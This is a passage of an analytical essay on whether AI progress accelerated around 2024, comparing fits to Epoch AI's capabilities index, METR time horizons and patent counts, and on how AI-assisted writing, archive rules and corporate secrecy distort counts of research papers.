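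The estimated breakpoint of April 2024 is surprisingly early, five months before the first reasoning models, and even its 90% interval ends in August 2024. Part of the explanation may be that the fit uses connected lines, which cannot show a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's newest analysis, with data from September 2026, the records of reasoning models rise by about 14.2 points a year and those of other models by 6.4. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in February 2024. A fit that forces the two lines to meet would therefore date a September jump to early 2024.

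But models without reasoning seem to have sped up too. In the same data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next twelve months. The slope of 6.4 averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the flat year may be partly measurement error. If the flat year was real, reasoning cannot fully explain the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that around that time developers were also relying more on reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation per answer.

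METR's time horizons grew faster in the same period. The original doubling time was seven months, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent figure at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95-fold |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85-fold |
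| Epoch Capabilities Index, other models against reasoning models | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2-fold |
| Time horizon, METR's 2025 paper | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 1.75-fold |
| Time horizon, *METR Time Horizons* | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 3.5 months | 2-fold |

The five rows cover many of the same systems, and the first three use closely related methods, so they are not independent confirmations. Epoch AI also got a smaller figure from METR's data, a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

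The speed-up in time horizons probably does not come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. That scale could create a speed-up because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, and the leading systems crossed that range between early 2023 and late 2024. But METR's published horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, which do not depend on that scale. The capabilities index, which has no such range of similar difficulty, also sped up at about the same time.

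### A logistic curve through the same horizons

Ge and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data in February 2026. Their logistic curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, and a logistic curve's percentage growth rate at that point is half its initial value. Their curve therefore implies that the doubling time had become twice as long by mid-2025, whereas the estimates in the table show it roughly halving.

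The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues don't state the unit, but it must be squared minutes, because the longest horizon in their data is only about 162 minutes. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 for the exponential.

When horizons are measured in minutes, the mean squared error depends almost entirely on the latest systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 162 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% is off by 16 minutes, which adds 17 to the mean squared error over 15 systems. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its actual horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 2. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds, and an error of a factor of ten there adds less than 0.01. A curve can therefore fit six years of data badly and still have a low mean squared error if it passes close to the last few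 points.

METR fitted its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm, not errors in minutes. The whole gap could also come from very few systems, since missing a single one by 71 minutes would produce an error of 340. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 348 minutes, so a miss of that size is within the measurement uncertainty.

Another result in the same paper makes the comparison look even less informative. Ge and colleagues also tried a model that combines two exponential curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. With the reasoning part set close to zero, it becomes METR's single exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. But its error is 2,875, because they fitted it to successes and failures on tasks, not to horizons in minutes. The errors therefore reflect what each fit minimised more than the shape of growth.

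Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these errors, which are all in-sample, can't be compared fairly. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

### The ceiling and later measurements

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The longest measured time horizons around 6 June 2025 were 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the inflection point was on that date, the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

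METR had already published a horizon above the curve's ceiling when the paper appeared. In December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though the 95% interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes includes the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, according to the update list in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling.

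The last point on METR's chart is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May 2026. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates made before the measurement also show how uncertain results at that length were. Donahue expected 16 hours, while Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected about 40, which is longer than METR's longest task.

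METR objects more generally to logistic fits because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when growth has not yet slowed. For example, one more system in the data would have considerably changed the 200-minute ceiling, which proved wrong.

Ge and colleagues' preferred model is harder to refute. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for basic abilities, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024, and one for reasoning, with an inflection point on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. METR's chart ends two months too early to test for that flattening. When METR last updated the page, it had not measured GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

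They also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves, to explain how separate technologies that each level off can together look like exponential growth. In the theorem, growth is fastest before the first inflection point and slows at each one after it. With two equal technologies, the growth rate halves at the first inflection point and falls to about zero at the second. That does not match the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because it counts reasoning only for models that have it, so a new technology can arrive suddenly. The forecast then depends on whether another new technology arrives, which Ge and colleagues say cannot be determined from the data.

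### Two logistic curves for European patents

In *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, Rusek, Kleszcz and Cabellos-Aparicio (2022) collected 10,759 AI patent families from the European Union and the United Kingdom, published between 1990 and September 2021. The sum of two logistic curves fitted the running total well, whereas a single curve fitted it badly. They linked the first curve to older AI methods and the second to deep learning, which took off after 2012.

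The two curves level off at a combined 50,288 patents, almost five times the total at the time. The deep-learning curve reaches its midpoint on 26 July 2024, when publication peaks at just over 17 patents a day. Rusek and colleagues expected the total to begin levelling off after 2025.

The ceiling is much less certain than the reported margins suggest. The curves were fitted to patents published before September 2020, and the following year's patents were kept to check the fit. Deep-learning patents had by then reached only about a tenth of their estimated ceiling, too early for a slowdown to show clearly. The reported standard deviations, 542 patents for the ceiling and 24 days for the midpoint, come from an approximation that treats the parameters as independent. But a higher ceiling with a later midpoint would fit early data nearly as well, so the true margins must be far wider.

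The forecast was still surprisingly close for 2023 and 2024. The curves imply that the number of patents published each year would grow by about 24% in 2023 and 9% in 2024, then shrink by 6% in 2025. Stanford HAI's worldwide counts of AI patents granted grew by 30% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The match is probably a coincidence, since about three quarters of those patents were Chinese. Outside China, grants fell by about 9% in 2024, a sharper slowdown than the curves predict.

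AI patenting slowed at about the time Rusek and colleagues expected, but these counts can't be used to test their ceiling. Testing it would require repeating their search with the same countries and the same 76 patent classes to see whether the yearly number kept falling after 2025. Even if it did, the ceiling might not last, because generative AI could add a third curve to their two. The first curve levels off at about 6,200 patents, and Europe had passed that total long before 2021 because of deep learning.

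### Signs of another change in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview led some analysts to suspect a second acceleration. Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index, probably from a larger set of internal tests with more programming and agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps. Todd reads Anthropic's version as showing about six months of progress in two months.

The size of the apparent speed-up depends on where one places the break. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the pace on Anthropic's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. The second estimate measures little more than the difference between two models released two months apart.

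Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training computation, and suggested watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend on Epoch AI's index. The next two models to set a record were only slightly above it, GPT-5.5 Pro by 1.6 points in April and Claude Fable 5 by 0.5 points in June.

By mid-August, no model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then, but the score was still above the lower end of the 90% interval, 161.2, so the pause was not clear evidence of a slowdown. The pause had lasted 65 days, a little longer than any other gap between records since April 2025. Two earlier gaps between reasoning models had lasted more than three months.

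Whether the time horizon seems to be accelerating also depends on the success rate used. At 50% success, Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend since 2024, though well within the margin of error. At 80%, it was on the trend or slightly below. A reader's comment on *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% horizon as returning to its earlier, slower pace after o3. The difference between the two horizons may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed METR's finding that assuming that all systems share one slope makes success rates easier to predict, and under that assumption the two horizons must grow at the same pace.

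In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. Outsiders cannot check this index the way they can check Epoch AI's.

About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

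The two statements are compatible. If each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, help from AI may be keeping the pace steady. Faster releases also need not mean faster progress, because a company can divide the same yearly gain among more models. The effect of AI's help may also be too small for the method of Ho and colleagues to detect, since it tests for a twofold change. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimates that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power.

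### Which curves are still possible

The data fairly clearly rule out time horizons growing by a constant number of minutes a year or levelling off at three hours. A constant growth rate since 2023 is also unlikely for the time horizon, the capabilities index or the mathematics index, because it predicted later results worse than curves that allow for acceleration. A constant growth rate still describes WeirdML best.

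The evidence on hyperbolic growth is mixed. METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison covered models released up to March 2025 and so missed most of the fast period. On Epoch AI's newer data, several continually accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines.

The records since 2024 suggest that the pace changed once and has been steady since. Reasoning models gained 14.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. In Epoch AI's earlier two-segment fit, the pace rose 1.85-fold between segments whose midpoints are about two years apart. If it had kept rising at that rate, the gain after GPT-5 would have been about 19 points a year. Given the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score, the actual gain could be anywhere from 11 to 19, so continual acceleration is only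 just consistent with the data.

A recent slowdown would be just as hard to detect. If progress after Claude Fable 5 had dropped back to 6.4 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, the best score would reach 166.1 by the end of December 2026. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that date begins at 166.2. A drop in pace of more than half in June would therefore have taken more than six months to show up in the index.

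## Whether AI-written papers and unpublished research spoil the counts

A fitted growth rate can also change when researchers are discovering just as much as before, because the documents being counted have changed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, authors have had language models to help them write, so papers take less effort and paper counts rise. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have disclosed less about how they build their models, which lowers the counts.

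Making papers easier to write can raise their growth rate sharply, but only temporarily. Suppose AI papers grow by 8.8% a year, the AI Index's long-run rate. Researchers then increase their output over two years until each writes a third more papers with no new results. The extra writing multiplies the count by √(4/3) = 1.155 each year, so growth rises almost 17 percentage points to 1.088 × 1.155 − 1, or 25.6%, and the doubling time falls from 8.2 years to 3.0. Growth returns to 8.8% once output per researcher levels off. Over a ten-year window that includes those two years, the extra writing adds only about 3 points a year, so it distorts recent growth rates far more than long-run ones.

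### Survey papers on arXiv

Survey papers, which summarize a field and need no new results, are among the easiest for a language model to write. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,063 computer-science papers posted to arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy". It used an open-source program to score how likely the text was to be AI-generated, and counted "abnormal" authors, who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators. The number of surveys, the average AI score and the number of abnormal authors all rose faster after 2022.

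This doesn't show how many surveys AI wrote, because a title search for "review" also finds papers about peer review or product reviews, and a fast-moving field attracts surveys whether people or AI write them. AI detectors also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues cite a detection company that gave high AI scores to 3.6% of arXiv papers in late 2022 and 6.2% a year later. ChatGPT had only just come out in late 2022, so many of the papers flagged then were probably false positives.

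Surveys are also too few to explain much of the growth in preprints. The sample averages about 2,000 surveys a year, while arXiv received 70,084 computer-science articles in 2022. Even if surveys had risen from zero to 5% of all submissions in four years, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth.

### Authors who start using language models

A better approach is to follow the same authors over time. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this using 2.1 million preprints from three archives, up to June 2024. It detects AI-assisted writing from differences in word frequency between older abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and counts an author as an AI adopter from the month of their first flagged abstract. Relative to similar authors who had not adopted AI, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on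 arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social sciences).

This evidence is indirect for AI research, because Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI categories so that the field's rapid growth would not affect their estimates.

The way they dated adoption also exaggerates the increase. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that the month before an author's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper. Months with few papers are the most likely to contain none. If authors write one paper a month on average and a detector flags a fifth of papers at random, output averages 0.8 papers in the month before the first flag and 1 in later months. Output then appears to rise by 25%, although the authors are writing at the same rate as before.

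To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with rules that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". Output seemed to rise by about 45% after the first flag, compared with 43% in their replication with the detector. The same detector gave a rise of about 12% on papers from before ChatGPT.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that the error is real but too small to explain the whole increase. In one check, they identified LLM adopters from papers written in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17% or 25% higher, depending on how strictly they defined AI-assisted writing, and the same procedure found no increase in older data. This check has no control group, so a general rise in submissions could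 account for part of the difference. A more cautious comparison, with a control group that included future adopters, found an increase of about 7%.

An increase of 7 to 25% is more believable than one of 36%, but Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the increase. Authors may start using AI when they already have more papers to write.

### A surge outside AI

Contaldi (2026) compared arXiv submissions across fields instead of using detectors. Between January 2022 and November 2025, submissions listed under computer science grew by 24% a year. The rest grew by 8.1% a year, about the archive's historical rate. Chatbots were available to everyone, so if they had made papers much easier to produce, other fields should have sped up too. Contaldi concludes that the faster growth in those years came from the expansion of AI research.

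Adopters could have written more papers without visibly raising the totals elsewhere, because they were a minority. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites estimates that by September 2024 up to 22% of computer science papers and about 9% of mathematics papers were written with AI assistance. If adopters wrote a quarter more papers than they otherwise would have, the total in mathematics rose by less than 2%. That is too little to notice when monthly submissions typically vary by 5% around their trend.

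In computer science, the same calculation gives a total about 4.6% higher by September 2024. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's release, this accounts for about 3 of the 24 percentage points of yearly growth. The figure is rough because the size of the effect was estimated in other fields, and the flagged papers may not include everything adopters wrote. Still, AI-assisted writing probably explains only a small part of the growth in AI papers up to 2024.

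Other fields did speed up later. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions without a computer-science listing were 17% above their trend, soon after companies released models that can carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi found no such break from trend in the main AI category, which grew by 43% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 41% a year earlier.

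The steady growth in AI submissions may hide an increase in AI-written papers. Contaldi measures the surge against a trend fitted to 2022–2025, which already includes any earlier effect of AI-assisted writing. In the main AI category, that trend was 47% a year, so submissions could keep growing very fast without exceeding it. If the number of human-written papers had started to level off, AI-written ones could have made up the difference and kept the total on trend.

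The extra papers may also contain new results if AI does the research as well as the writing. Contaldi thinks the newest tools can carry a research problem to completion, whereas earlier ones mainly helped with writing. In Contaldi's own study, an AI agent collected the data, did the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would normally have taken at least a week.

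### Submissions to AI conferences

Conference submissions have grown much faster than preprints. The table shows how many papers the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, reviewed, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026). Researchers submit papers the autumn before the conference, so the last two rows describe 2025 and 2026.

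| Edition of ICLR | Papers reviewed | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 44% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 65% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 115% |

Over the whole period, the number doubled about every 16 months. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found ICLR submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. AAAI, another large conference, sent 22,977 papers to full review for its 2026 edition.

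The latest jump at ICLR came despite a limit of twenty submissions per author. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a limit of five but still listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

Arbuzov and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether AI writing tools caused the jump. But AI research output probably didn't more than double in a year when computer-science preprints grew by only a third. Resubmission may explain part of the difference, because a rejected paper counts again when it is sent to another conference. If every rejected paper were resubmitted and each conference accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2024 and 2025, the average paper would count about three times.

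### When archives limit submissions

Archives have responded with rules that affect the counts. In autumn 2025, arXiv began enforcing its restrictions on computer-science reviews and position papers, which argue for an opinion. It told 404 Media that language models had made such papers fast and easy to write. Authors must now prove that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted the paper, The Decoder reports. Since reviews make up about 3% of computer-science submissions, this rule could lower one year's growth by at most about 4 percentage points.

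SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). A count of its AI papers would fall in those months even if research had not slowed.

Since January 2026, first-time authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, now risk a one-year suspension.

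The broadest rule took effect on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes the limit to a surge in monthly submissions, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions had also doubled over the eight years before September 2024, from 9,869.

Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's author cap on the grounds that moderators' time, rather than the amount of research, now determines how much science enters the record each month. So far, the cap has not had that effect. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 52% more than a year earlier. Most authors don't write enough to reach the cap. Even in mathematics, where growth was fastest, fewer than a quarter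 of the papers from September 2026 had an author with three or more that month.

For AI, even the size of the increase is uncertain. Avasthi writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, doubling at least every nine months. Contaldi's figures imply they only doubled over a similar period. The two may count different things, since an archive can reject or reclassify a submission before posting it.

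### Why patents should react later

AI-assisted drafting should take longer to affect patents. Applications are usually published eighteen months after filing, so one drafted with ChatGPT in the tool's first month would have appeared only in mid-2024, and any grant would usually have come later. Most of the grants that the AI Index counts up to 2024 must therefore come from applications written without such tools. Fees also discourage applicants from filing in bulk, and examiners can approve only a limited number of patents a year.

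### What companies keep to themselves

Companies build most notable AI models but write few of the most-cited papers. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Industry produced only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

The drop is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that companies publish fewer papers. Others may have written a larger number of highly cited papers, and the newest papers have had little time to collect citations. Companies also describe many models in technical reports, which publication databases may miss.

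There is clearer evidence that developers share less about their models. They did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and only four models had open-source code. In 2020, about as many models had open-source code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models.

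Secrecy probably has only a small effect on the number of papers. If companies wrote a tenth of all AI papers and stopped publishing over two years, growth would fall from 8.8% to 3.2% a year during that time, then recover. The count would end up 10% lower than it would otherwise have been, whereas the extra writing in the earlier example raised it by a third.

But the missing papers could be among the most important, because they would describe the methods behind the best systems. Companies still publish test scores for models whose methods they keep secret, so benchmark series include progress that paper counts miss. Secrecy can also reduce patent counts, because a patent application makes an invention public. The gap between growth in benchmark scores and growth in papers and patents could therefore widen just because companies became more secretive.

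### Can analysts correct the counts?

Weighting papers by citations doesn't correct for papers that add nothing, because those papers still cite others, even if few people cite them. If the number of papers rises by a third and each has as many references as before, the total number of citations also rises by a third, so a citation-weighted count would show the same inflation later. Counting the top 1% of papers by citations doesn't help either, because that group grows in proportion to the total. Citations are more useful for comparing groups of papers from the same year.

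Counting only accepted papers excludes much of the worst work. Wang and colleagues describe an automated system that wrote 166 complete AI papers. Reviewers scored 140 of them on a scale like ICLR's, and only about one in nine averaged 6, the score for a paper just good enough to accept.

But the number of accepted papers depends on the number submitted. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The count grew 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years, which is slightly faster than computer-science preprints grew over much of the same period. Accepted papers grow exactly as fast as submissions if conferences accept a fixed share of them, and don't grow if conferences accept a fixed number.

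Acceptance has also become less reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR's selection using reviewers' actual ratings and estimated what share of accepted papers a second set of reviewers would also accept. The share was 56% in 2023 and 47% in 2027, while random selection would give 32%. Most of the fall in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

Dividing papers by authors removes only part of the problem. In mathematics, the number of papers rose by 108% in the year to September 2026, but papers per author rose by just 14%. Contaldi attributes two thirds of the growth, measured in logarithms, to a larger number of authors. AI may have enabled some of them to write a paper they couldn't have written without it, and a count per author doesn't capture that effect.

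Experts could measure the problem directly by reading a fixed sample of papers and recording which ones contain new results, but this would be expensive. Studying language alone is cheaper but less informative, because papers can keep the same vocabulary while containing fewer new findings. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined the vocabulary, variety of wording and density of scientific terms in about 2.5 million full texts published from 2015 to 2025. It found that language models had had only a limited effect on research overall.

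Analysts measuring long-run growth can end the series in November 2025, before the surge in other fields. They would lose less than a year of data and could still compare AI with the rest of science. After that date the comparison is much less reliable, because the other fields no longer provide a stable baseline.
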